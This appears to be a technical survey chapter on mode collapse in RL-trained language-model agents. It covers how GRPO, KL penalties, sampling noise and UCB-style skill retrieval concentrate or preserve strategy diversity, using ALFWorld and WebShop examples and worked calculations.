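# Skill-library diversity and mode collapse in learned agents

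## Agents, skill libraries and what can collapse

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, reads the result, and chooses again until a task ends. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. The trained agent can succeed almost every time but almost always use the same strategy, even where other strategies, meaning solutions that differ in substance and not only in wording, would work. Researchers call this mode collapse, the concentration of probability or use on a few of the strategies that work. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an early family of image generators, some of which produced near-copies of a few pictures instead of the variety in their training data.

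Some agents also keep a skill library, a lasting store of written guidance from earlier attempts. A stored method remains available when the model's behavior changes, which may help preserve variety. But the agent still chooses what to look up and what to add, and those choices can also become less varied.

An agent that concentrates on one method loses little if that method is quick and always works. Concentration becomes a problem when a task does not fit the agent's usual method, or when ten attempts at a hard problem all fail for the same reason.

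### One task, four attempts

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of household chores that later work on agents uses heavily. One of its tasks is "heat some plate and put it in cabinet". *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a successful attempt in which its trained agent takes six actions. It goes to a countertop, takes a plate, goes to the microwave, heats the plate, goes to a cabinet and puts the plate inside. The kitchen also has stove burners, which do not work on plates, but the task description doesn't mention this.

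The policy is the trained model, viewed as a probability distribution over the agent's next action. A rollout is one complete attempt. The outcome reward scores only the end result, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that heats the plate but runs out of steps before reaching the cabinet gets 0, the same as one that never found a plate.

To turn such scores into training, many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes several rollouts on the same task, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. (The older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to supply one.) The advantage of rollout *i* is

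advantage*ᵢ* = (reward*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token, or word fragment, the model produced in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Two further terms in the objective limit the size of each update and keep the policy close to a reference model.

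Suppose the kitchen has a second plate in a drawer, and the agent makes four rollouts:

| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the plate from the countertop, uses the microwave | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | The same | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Searches the drawers first, takes that plate, uses the microwave | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Tries the stove burners until its steps run out | 0 | −1.73 |

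The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets 0.25/0.43 and the failure gets −0.75/0.43. Rollout 3 found a different route but gets the same value as the other successes, because the formula uses only the rewards, not how the agent obtained them. If all four had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean and the outcomes would not push the agent in any direction.

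### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

In Skill1, a skill has two parts, a strategy and a description of when to use it. For the plate task, the agent retrieved a skill that came from a different task, heating a plate and putting it in a fridge. According to its description, the skill is for heating with a microwave, "especially when stove burners are not effective", and its strategy records that microwave 1 worked where the burners had failed. The agent had used this skill 593 times.

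Other systems divide the text a little differently. *SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. Its "Systematic Exploration" skill, for instance, tells the agent to search every plausible surface or container once before returning to any. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more formally as a condition for relevance, a procedure, a criterion for stopping, and an interface for combining with other skills. Short text skills like the microwave one mostly supply the condition and the procedure, and leave the model to work out the rest.

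A skill's life has three stages in the scheme of Shi and colleagues:

- **Selection.** The policy writes a one-sentence search query. A small model with fixed weights turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meaning lie close together, and returns the five skills whose descriptions lie nearest. The policy ranks the five and takes the top one.
- **Use.** The strategy text goes into the policy's prompt while it acts, with a warning that past lessons may be outdated.
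- **Distillation.** After the rollout the policy writes a new strategy and description from what happened. The new skill enters the library only if the rollout succeeded.

"Distillation" also commonly means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, but not here. The survey *SoK* (2026), which Shi and colleagues cite for their life cycle, divides it more finely into seven stages, including separate ones for storage and for the later revision or retirement of a skill. The coarser scheme is convenient for questions about narrowing because distillation determines which skills are available and selection determines which of them are used.

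### From Voyager to trained libraries

Skill libraries for language-model agents became prominent before anyone trained the agents to use them. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft with its weights fixed and stored each working routine as a program. The system indexed every program by an embedding of its description and retrieved the five most relevant for a new task. A program entered the library only after a second instance of GPT-4, acting as critic, judged that it had completed its task.

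Voyager's skill library helped most on unfamiliar tasks. In a new world, on four tasks it had not seen before, Voyager succeeded in all three tries at each and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 and failed once. The stream of tasks kept the library varied. A separate prompt asked GPT-4 to propose new goals with the aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible", so Voyager learned new kinds of skills by taking on new kinds of tasks, without any reward for variety.

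*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) brought reinforcement learning to skill libraries. Its method, SAGE, trains an agent on pairs of similar tasks, so that functions written for the first are available in the second, and adds a bonus for successful reuse. SAGE subtracts the mean reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On AppWorld, a benchmark of practical chores done through software interfaces, the SAGE agent completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 51.8% for a GRPO agent without a library.

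SkillRL, by Xia and colleagues, returned to skills in plain language. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, writes them from the agent's successes and failures, and the library grew from 55 skills to 100 over training. The agent scored 89.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for plain GRPO. Xia and colleagues credit the skills for that gap, but without first training the agent to imitate examples from o3, the score fell to 65.2%, below plain GRPO, which complicates their claim. The separation between reading and writing skills matters more for narrowing than the score does. The reward trains the policy that reads the skills but has no effect on the weights of the model that writes them. Skill1 removed that separation by having one policy select, use and write skills, with training signals for all three derived from the task outcome.

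### The two test environments

Much of the evidence comes from two simulators. One of them, ALFWorld, has six task types, each with a fixed pair of goal templates. Results tables usually shorten the task names to Pick, Look, Clean, Heat, Cool and Pick2.

| Task type | Goal template | Training tasks | Test tasks, familiar rooms | Test tasks, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put an object in a place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
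| Examine in Light | look at an object under a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | clean an object, then place it | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat an object, then place it | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | cool an object, then place it | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick Two & Place | find two objects and place both | 813 | 24 | 17 |

The agent acts through short commands such as "open", "take" and "heat", and a command that fails returns only "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues set a limit of 50 steps, which Skill1 keeps. The test sets are small, so one failure among the 23 heating tasks in new rooms changes the heating score by more than four points. The tasks also leave modest room for strategy. The agent has to find a plate, heat it and put it away in that order, so rollouts can differ mainly in where it searches, which plate it takes and how it recovers from mistakes.

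WebShop is looser. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products and collected 12,087 written instructions from crowd workers. The agent types searches, clicks through results, picks options such as size or colour, and buys one item. Its reward is a fraction:

reward = type match × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (required attributes + required options + 1)

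One WebShop instruction is to buy a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in rain, has puffy soles and costs under 90 dollars. The instruction has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so buying a shoe of the right type that lacks only the soft sole gives a reward of 3/4. WebShop's score is the average reward times 100, while its success rate counts only purchases that get the full reward of 1. Yao and colleagues point out that a purchase can get full reward without being the product the instruction's writer had in mind, since many items may satisfy "I want a red shirt". So there are often many right answers, and many searches that lead to them.

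Neither environment gives marks for variety. An agent with a single strategy that always works gets a perfect result on both.

### Three things that can narrow

An agent can lose diversity in the strategies its policy produces for one task, in the contents of its skill library, or in how it uses those contents. It can easily lose one of these kinds of diversity without losing the others.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's policy has collapsed. If the agent goes to the countertop first in 98 of 100 runs of the plate task, when starting with the drawers would have worked as well, its strategies for that task have narrowed, regardless of which skills its library contains.

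A library's contents become less varied when it fills with copies. *SkillCenter* (2026) reports that 24,988 of the 216,938 skills in one collection, or 11.5%, belong to clusters of near-duplicates. The check compares overlapping five-word sequences, so it detects skills that differ only in a version string and a date but would miss skills that give the same advice in different words. The share of skills that repeat a strategy may well be higher than 11.5%.

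Skills can be used unevenly even when the collection is varied. In *Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of published skills, web search makes up 1.4% of the listings but has the highest mean downloads of any category, at 1,268. *SkVM* (2026) also finds long-tailed downloads on two public skill platforms. Downloads are only a rough proxy for agents' use of skills, because they record what people install, which may not match what a trained agent retrieves. Reinforcement learning also did not produce this pattern.

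A hypothetical example shows how the diversity of a library's contents can differ from the diversity of its use. An agent consults a library of 1,000 distinct skills 10,000 times, and ten skills account for 9,900 of those consultations. The other 990 skills share the remaining 100, so at least 890 are never used. An audit of the contents alone would miss this collapse in use. If the library instead held 1,000 rewordings of the microwave skill, each consulted ten times, use would be perfectly even, but the agent would have only one distinct skill.

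Even the ten favourites in the original library could all be ways of saying "use the microwave", or they could cover heating, cooling, cleaning, searching drawers and recovering from a failed command, which might be most of what an agent needs in a world with six types of task. The 593 uses of Skill1's microwave skill are ambiguous too, since they could come from a narrow agent or from a good general rule in a kitchen where burners never heat plates.

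For this reason, some researchers report a library's contents and its use separately. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) lists the number of skills and categories in one set of columns and how unevenly they are reused in another. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a compact library and used it more often than GPT-4o used its larger one.

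The skills an agent retrieves also don't fully determine what its policy does. An agent can retrieve a different skill each time, ignore it and walk to the same countertop. It can also retrieve "Systematic Exploration" every time and take a new route through each kitchen, because that skill doesn't specify the order of search.

The reward might be able to prevent this narrowing at some of the three levels, or variety might have to come from elsewhere, as it came from the proposed tasks in Voyager. A plain outcome reward contains no term for variety, but Shi and colleagues say that their outcome-derived reward discourages under-performing skills that resemble existing ones. Other researchers have added explicit rewards for being rare, useful later or different.

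## Why outcome rewards favour strategies that are already common

An outcome reward is the same for every success, so an agent that always takes the plate from the countertop scores no better than one that takes it from the drawer on half its runs. Yet training on such rewards tends to produce agents that stick to one strategy. The preference must come from something else in the training, and researchers disagree about what.

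### A reward with no preference among successes

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy uses strategy y on a given task. When a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average reward equals the total probability of success, Z:

average reward = Z = sum of π(y) over every strategy y that works

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy with all its probability on correct answers maximises this quantity, whether it puts everything on one answer, spreads its probability evenly, or does something in between. This is because the formula only adds up the probabilities of correct answers, the total cannot exceed 1, and each of these policies reaches 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same situation as a landscape that is flat across an infinite set of best policies.

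Even when an agent often fails, its average reward does not depend on how its successes are divided among strategies. A policy that uses three working strategies with probabilities 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 succeeds 45% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.45. A policy that uses each of them with probability 0.15 has the same success rate and average reward.

GRPO doesn't distinguish between successful strategies either, because it gives every success in a group the same advantage. But a reward that treats successful strategies alike shouldn't by itself reduce or increase variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) conclude that binary rewards alone do not favour concentration, which results from the way training optimises them.

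### What one training step does

An agent in training learns from its own rollouts, and a common strategy appears in more of them. If the common strategy succeeds six times in a group of rollouts and a rarer one succeeds once, training reinforces the common strategy six times and the rarer one once, by the same amount each time. The next group then contains even more of the common strategy.

The simplest model of this loop gives the policy one adjustable number, a logit, for each strategy. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the ratio between two strategies depends only on the difference between their logits. For this model, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the expected update:

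change in logit *i* = step size × *pᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − average reward)

The factor *pᵢ* appears because the policy produces outcome *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The bracketed term is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Now apply the formula to the policy with working strategies at 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 and failure at 0.55. The average reward is 0.45, so each success has an advantage of 0.55 and failure has −0.45. With a step size of 1:

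| Outcome | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.30 | +0.55 | +0.165 | 0.376 |
| Strategy B | 0.10 | +0.55 | +0.055 | 0.112 |
| Strategy C | 0.05 | +0.55 | +0.0275 | 0.055 |
| Failure | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.2475 | 0.457 |

A was 3.0 times as likely as B before the step. Its logit gained 0.11 more than B's, so the ratio rises to 3.0 × e^0.11, or about 3.35. All three strategies have become more likely, and failure has become less likely. Tracking only how often the agent uses C would therefore miss that C's share of the successes fell from 11.1% to 10.1%.

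Lochab and colleagues reach the same result by counting rollouts. In a group of K rollouts, a strategy with probability *p* appears K × *p* times on average, and every successful rollout gets the same advantage. The expected change in the log ratio of two successful strategies' probabilities is therefore proportional to the difference between those probabilities. They describe a drift towards the more common strategy that speeds up as this difference grows.

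That description holds only while the advantage stays the same size, and it shrinks as the agent improves. In the softmax model the drift per step equals the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the failure rate. The next table keeps A, B and C in the same proportions and raises the overall success rate:

| Success rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Drift in log ratio | Drift with GRPO's division |
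|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.221 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the drift fade more slowly, because that deviation also shrinks when nearly every rollout succeeds. At a 99% success rate the division leaves about ten times as much drift as the undivided formula. (The last column assumes large groups, in which the group's average and spread match the policy's.)

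In real groups, the fading shows up as missing updates. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets 16 successes out of 16 in about 85% of its groups, and those groups produce no update. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) covers training runs on school mathematics problems in which the share of problems with no usable signal grew over time, most visibly for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model.

### Strategies too rare to appear

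A strategy can receive a push only if it turns up. The chance that a strategy with probability *p* appears at least once among K rollouts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^K

A strategy that a model uses 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 rollouts, and just under an 8% chance in a group of eight. Lochab and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight rollouts per problem in each of two passes over the data, for a total of 16 per problem. A strategy that started at 1% on some problem and stayed there had about a 15% chance of ever appearing in training on that problem. The main experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues used eight passes of 16 rollouts, which would have given the same strategy a 72% chance of appearing at least once.

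As a strategy becomes less likely, the expected push it receives shrinks, and d'Aliberti and colleagues show that its probability and this push approach zero together. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a strategy irreversible once its probability falls well below 1/K. That is a little strong, because the formula has no sharp cut-off and a rare strategy still appears occasionally.

Lochab and colleagues also argue that an unsampled strategy loses probability when others gain, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1. This holds only once failure has little probability left to lose. In the worked step, failure loses so much that an outcome with an unchanged logit would become about 6% more likely, though it would still fall behind A, which gained about 25%.

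Rarity also matters less when no other strategy works. If a rare strategy produces the only success in a group of 16, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +0.58 for each success in the plate-task example. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce an unusual solution to a hard task. The rare strategy is at a disadvantage when a more common one also succeeds, as is usual once an agent is competent.

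The formulas above give each strategy its own logit, so they don't account for spillover from training, which could help or hurt rare strategies. A language model's strategies share most of their parts. The drawer route and the countertop route both end with heating the plate and putting it in the cabinet, so training on one will partly reinforce the other. Training on the countertop route may also make the agent more likely to go to the countertop in kitchens where it would otherwise have started with the drawers.

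### Disagreement over the cause

Researchers suspected that the update rule was at fault before GRPO was introduced. In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn (2023) considered a model that chooses between "wedding", with reward 1, and "party", with reward 0.5. The baseline is the last reward received. Each "party" lowers the baseline, so the next "wedding" again scores better than expected and gains more probability, and this can go on without limit.

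Commenters objected that the oscillation comes from how the example estimates its baseline, and some said the usual cause is insufficient exploration. Turner later added that evidence suggested training on human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than the post assumed. The example also has unequal rewards, so it shows that training can reinforce a better option indefinitely, which is a different problem from equally good options diverging.

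Sinha and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim. They argue that collapse results from maximising average reward itself, and would occur even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. They attribute it to the factor *pᵢ* in the update, which multiplies an outcome's reinforcement by its current probability.

They illustrate this with a small grid that has two end points worth the same reward. An agent can reach one by 35 paths and the other by seven. An agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its rollouts went to the end point with more paths, even with an added bonus for randomness. This is good evidence against the idea that agents collapse only because they never find the alternatives. It also suggests why an agent might settle on the countertop, since a strategy that can be carried out in many slightly different ways starts with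 more total probability than one that works in only a few.

That paper's abstract and main theorem describe different dynamics, though. In the abstract, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes "evolves linearly in their reward difference". If so, two strategies with equal rewards would keep the same ratio, with no collapse between them. Theorem 3.1 instead gives the rate of change as *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*, where *a* is the advantage. For two working strategies, this is the drift in the worked step, and it favours the more common one. The appendix proves the theorem, which is the version that supports the paper's argument for equal rewards.

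The claim that the result holds regardless of entropy bonuses (rewards for randomness) or penalties for diverging from the starting model is also weaker than it sounds. The theorem requires the objective to remain average reward, and adding either term changes the objective.

Lochab and colleagues attribute the collapse to both the randomness of sampling and an objective that rewards all correct outputs equally. They tested this in a setting small enough to compute exactly, with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and a softmax policy trained with GRPO for 300 steps. When the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened from a milder 1.5:1.2:1 start. From an exactly even start, one output still came to dominate in every run, but it was the first output in three runs and each of the other two in one.

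The two accounts differ when strategies start out equally likely. According to Theorem 3.1, three equally likely successful strategies receive equal expected updates and remain tied. In practice, sampling noise breaks the tie. If a group contains six successes from three equally likely strategies, the chance of exactly two each is about 12%, so one strategy usually gets ahead, and the feedback loop then enlarges its lead. Sinha and colleagues accept that noise breaks exact ties, so the two accounts mostly agree about the loop and differ over what to call its cause.

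If the starting model clearly prefers one strategy, repeated training runs should settle on that strategy. If it has no preference, each run may settle on a different one, so separately trained agents could differ from one another even though each agent's own behaviour is not varied.

### What KL regularisation preserves

GRPO keeps a policy close to a reference model, usually the starting model, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. One might expect the penalty to protect variety, since the starting model usually has more of it.

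GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the policy would look like if training solved this penalised problem perfectly. For the usual form of the penalty the answer has a simple formula:

best π(y) is proportional to starting π(y) × exp(*r*(y) / β)

Strategies that earn the same reward have the same exponential factor, so they keep the ratio they had in the starting model, which is 6:2:1 for A, B and C. With a weak penalty, failure almost disappears and the three take about 67%, 22% and 11% of the probability. The penalty therefore never raises a rare strategy relative to an equally rewarded common one, whatever the value of β. But it doesn't require collapse either, unless the starting model was already close to it.

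Unequal rewards have a far larger effect. Suppose two strategies are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the strategy with the higher reward ends up e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. Even a bonus of 0.01 for using fewer steps would make the shorter of two successful routes about 22,000 times as likely. A designer who adds such a bonus as a tie-breaker may in effect rule out every longer route.

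Although A starts out three times as likely as B, B's reward would need to exceed A's by only β × ln 3, or about 0.0011 at that value of β, to make the two equally likely in the ideal solution. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this relation in a small simulation in which the rarer option had the higher reward. They predicted from the formula that the preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They base their remedy on such reward adjustments.

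Calculations by Dymetman show how weak these penalties are. To reach 90% success, β should be about 0.23 if the starting model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A value of 0.001 is hundreds of times smaller, so the ideal policy it defines almost never fails, and even a small difference in reward outweighs the penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues word their conclusion more broadly in the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They list equal rewards among the common settings in which the ideal solution tends to concentrate on a single region, regardless of the training algorithm. By their own formula, equal rewards lead to this only if the starting model strongly favours one region. That may often be true of language models, but the concentration then comes from the starting model rather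 than the objective.

One of their experiments suggests that the ideal solution isn't the whole explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across many penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The ideal solution would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so if the model produced 2 at all often before training, these runs favoured 1 more than the ideal solution would. Sampling noise can explain any run that settled on 2, but the ideal solution can't.

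*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which also analyses training with a KL penalty, helps to reconcile these results by identifying two biases. The first is that, if training had access to every correct solution, each would gain probability in proportion to what it had at the start. This widens the absolute gap between A and B but leaves their ratio unchanged, as in the formula of GX-Chen and colleagues. The second is that solutions that were more likely at the start are also more likely to be reinforced at all. This changes the ratio, because a solution that never comes up in training gets no share of the gain.

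The penalty can't be a necessary cause of collapse, since Lochab and colleagues still saw collapse with it switched off. It can slow collapse, but its effect is weak when collapse is near. In the softmax model, the penalty's gradient with respect to a strategy's logit is also multiplied by *pᵢ*, so it does almost nothing to restore a strategy that has nearly vanished.

### When the model cannot represent the ideal

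Dymetman starts from the same ideal solution and asks whether a language model can reach it. As the penalty weakens, this solution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its failures removed and its successes left in their original proportions. One could sample from the filtered model by running the starting model and discarding every failure. A trained policy has to produce the same distribution directly, one token at a time, which can be much harder.

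A small example shows the difficulty. Each sequence has three tokens, each token has three possible values, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The starting model generates the last token from both earlier ones. The trained policy can use only the middle one, so it has no direct way to match the last token to the first.

Dymetman trained this restricted policy with progressively weaker penalties. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, which it can produce by copying the previous token each time. At β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%, and at β = 0.01 it had 99.6%. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six correct sequences that the policy dropped first.

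Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to this restriction. A policy can easily memorise one correct answer, but covering all the correct answers in the right proportions requires coordinated choices at every token. When the penalty is weak, a small gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so training moves the policy towards the answers it can produce most reliably.

The restriction explains only part of the collapse in the example. If the restricted policy is never wrong, each middle token has to determine the last token and therefore the first one as well. Such a policy can produce at most three of the nine sequences, but the restriction doesn't force it to produce only one. A policy that varied the first token and then always copied the previous one could produce all three repeated-token sequences and always be correct. It would also score higher on the penalised objective than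 a policy with one sequence, because it would stay closer to the starting model.

The remaining part of the collapse must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman's control experiment supports this. An unrestricted policy can represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when trained from the starting model with a weak penalty. Starting from a solution trained with a stronger penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

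Dymetman also compares the collapsed policy with a restricted policy fitted directly to the filtered model. The fitted policy is far more varied, but only 39% of its sequences are correct, so an agent's developer might reasonably prefer the collapsed one. If a model can't represent all the correct answers without also producing wrong ones, it has to lose some variety to be accurate. It is unclear whether large language models have this limitation on ordinary agent tasks. A policy that can already take either the countertop route or the drawer route seems likely to have the capacity to keep both.

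### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues say that softmax policies trained on average reward drift toward strategies that are already common, because a slightly more likely outcome gets a larger update "even when rewards (and thus advantages) are equal". But their equation multiplies each outcome's probability by its advantage. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the updates are zero and the ratios between outcome probabilities do not change. The drift between equally good strategies therefore occurs only while the policy sometimes does worse than they do.

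Failures never vanish in the softmax model, so the drift never stops. If there is a single way to fail, the failure rate eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/time. The accumulated drift still grows without limit, but so slowly that the leading strategy's advantage over the others grows as a power of training time, and not exponentially, as Sinha and colleagues describe. d'Aliberti and colleagues also find that one strategy ends up with all the probability in the limit of an idealised model of this kind. A real training run stops long before any limit, and how much variety it retains depends on how lopsided the policy was when failures became rare.

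The result also depends on how the algorithm measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient measures it by the change in logits. A natural policy gradient measures it by the change in the policy's probabilities, which cancels the factor *pᵢ*, so each logit changes by its advantage alone. In the worked example, the logits of A, B and C would each rise by 0.55 and the logit of failure would fall by 0.45. Success would rise from 45% to about 69% in one step, and A would remain exactly three times as likely as B. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues describes these dynamics, in which only a difference in reward can change the ratio between two probabilities.

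Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse several training methods under this kind of update. They find that GRPO preserves the proportions among correct solutions, while STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, still has a feedback loop and converges on a single solution. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pushes the preferred answers towards equal probability. Their prediction for GRPO's expected effect on two equally good strategies is the opposite of Lochab and colleagues', because the two theories assume different forms of the update.

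Even when the proportions are preserved on average, they change in any single run because each group is a small random sample, and a strategy that happens to appear more often than expected gets more reinforcement. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves them.

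Under pure drift, being common gives a strategy no advantage in any one step, but it does make the strategy more likely to survive. In the standard model from population genetics, the chance that a variant eventually takes over equals its starting share, so A would take over in about 67% of runs, B in 22% and C in 11%. The average over many runs would show no narrowing, even though nearly every agent would end up with one strategy.

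Lochab and colleagues compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball and returns it along with another of the same colour. The classic urn fits neutral drift better than it fits their own theorem. Its expected proportions stay constant, and the actual proportions usually settle at a random mixture, without one colour taking over.

Random drift in GRPO also stops once every rollout succeeds, because a group with no failures produces no update. An agent that learns a task quickly could therefore reach nearly perfect success with much of its variety intact, while one that keeps failing occasionally for a long time has more opportunity to lose it. Training longer on an easy task also reduces variety less than the feedback loop alone would suggest.

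In theory, some algorithms can maximise average reward without collapse. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) studies methods that train a policy alongside a second model that estimates how well the policy will do. It shows that these methods favour the more random of the best policies, even without an explicit bonus for randomness. The proof covers only simple linear models with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't predict what a language-model agent will do.

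Language-model training does not exactly match either idealised update, because strategies share parameters, and optimisers rescale gradients in ways that none of these theories includes. On a 3-billion-parameter model, d'Aliberti and colleagues found less variety after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, which suggests that training strongly tends to reduce variety but does not always do so.

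## How retrieval and pruning rules concentrate or spread the use of skills

An agent's use of its skill library can narrow even if the model's weights never change. Many agents keep a utility score for each skill, a running average of the outcomes of the rollouts that used it, and rank skills partly by that score. When a retrieved skill does well, its rank rises and the agent becomes more likely to retrieve it again. A new skill has no record, so it may rank too low for the agent ever to try it.

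This loop can reduce diversity more than the one in the policy. The policy samples its actions, so a rare strategy still appears in an occasional rollout, but a retrieval rule that always takes the top-ranked skill never retrieves a lower-ranked one.

### An established skill and a newcomer

Suppose an agent has used its microwave skill five times, with four successes, and has just stored a new heating skill that would work equally well for the current task. The utility score is the share of successful uses, and a skill with no uses starts at 0, so the microwave skill scores 0.8 and the new skill scores 0.

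A greedy rule retrieves the skill with the highest utility, so it picks the established skill in all ten rollouts. Even if all ten failed, that skill's utility would fall only to 4/15 (0.27), still above the new skill's 0. Giving new skills a high starting score guarantees them one try but little more. A new skill with an 80% success rate has a 20% chance of failing that first try, after which its score is 0 and the greedy rule stops retrieving it.

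Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for skills with little evidence behind them. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL*, use this version in their system, D2Skill:

UCB score = utility + *c* × √( ln(1 + *N*) / (1 + *n*) )

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has retrieved this skill, *N* is the total for all skills, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent uses a skill and grows slowly while it uses others. With *c* = 1 and one plausible run of outcomes, the ten retrievals go as follows:

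| Retrieval | Score, established skill | Score, newcomer | Agent retrieves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.34 | Established | Success |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.39 | Newcomer | Success |
| 3 | 1.38 | 2.02 | Newcomer | Success |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.86 | Newcomer | Failure |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.43 | Newcomer | Success |
| 6 | 1.42 | 1.44 | Newcomer | Success |
| 7 | 1.43 | 1.44 | Newcomer | Success |
| 8 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Established (tie) | Success |
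| 9 | 1.43 | 1.45 | Newcomer | Success |
| 10 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Established (tie) | Success |

The agent keeps the new skill after it fails in the fourth retrieval because there is still little evidence about it. After the seventh retrieval, both skills have five successes in six uses, and the agent alternates between them from then on.

The result depends on *c*. With *c* = 0.05, the value in D2Skill, the new skill's first score would be 0.07 against 0.83, and the agent would not try it in any of the ten retrievals. The small value makes more sense in D2Skill itself, because its utility score measures how much more the agent succeeds with a skill than without skills. That difference is often close to 0, so a small bonus can change the ranking.

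UCB also doesn't protect variety as such. If one skill is clearly better than the others, the rule tests them all and then mostly uses the best one. It keeps equally good skills in use, but it treats each library entry as a separate skill, and several entries may contain the same strategy.

### What near-duplicates do

Suppose a library has six equally good entries, five of which reword the microwave skill and one of which uses a different method. UCB moves towards using the six entries equally, so the microwave advice ends up with about five-sixths of the retrievals.

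Near-duplicate skills also crowd out other skills when a retrieval system returns only a few. On ALFWorld, D2Skill puts at most three skills about the whole task into the prompt, so three rewordings of the same advice would fill all three slots. Ranking by similarity makes this likely, because the rewordings are all similar to the same queries.

Copies also split the evidence about how well a skill works. If a skill has an 80% success rate, 30 uses give it a fairly reliable record. Splitting those uses evenly among five copies leaves each with only six, too few for a reliable record, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one copy succeeds in no more than half its uses. A system that ranks or removes skills by utility would then treat identical advice as good in one entry and poor in another.

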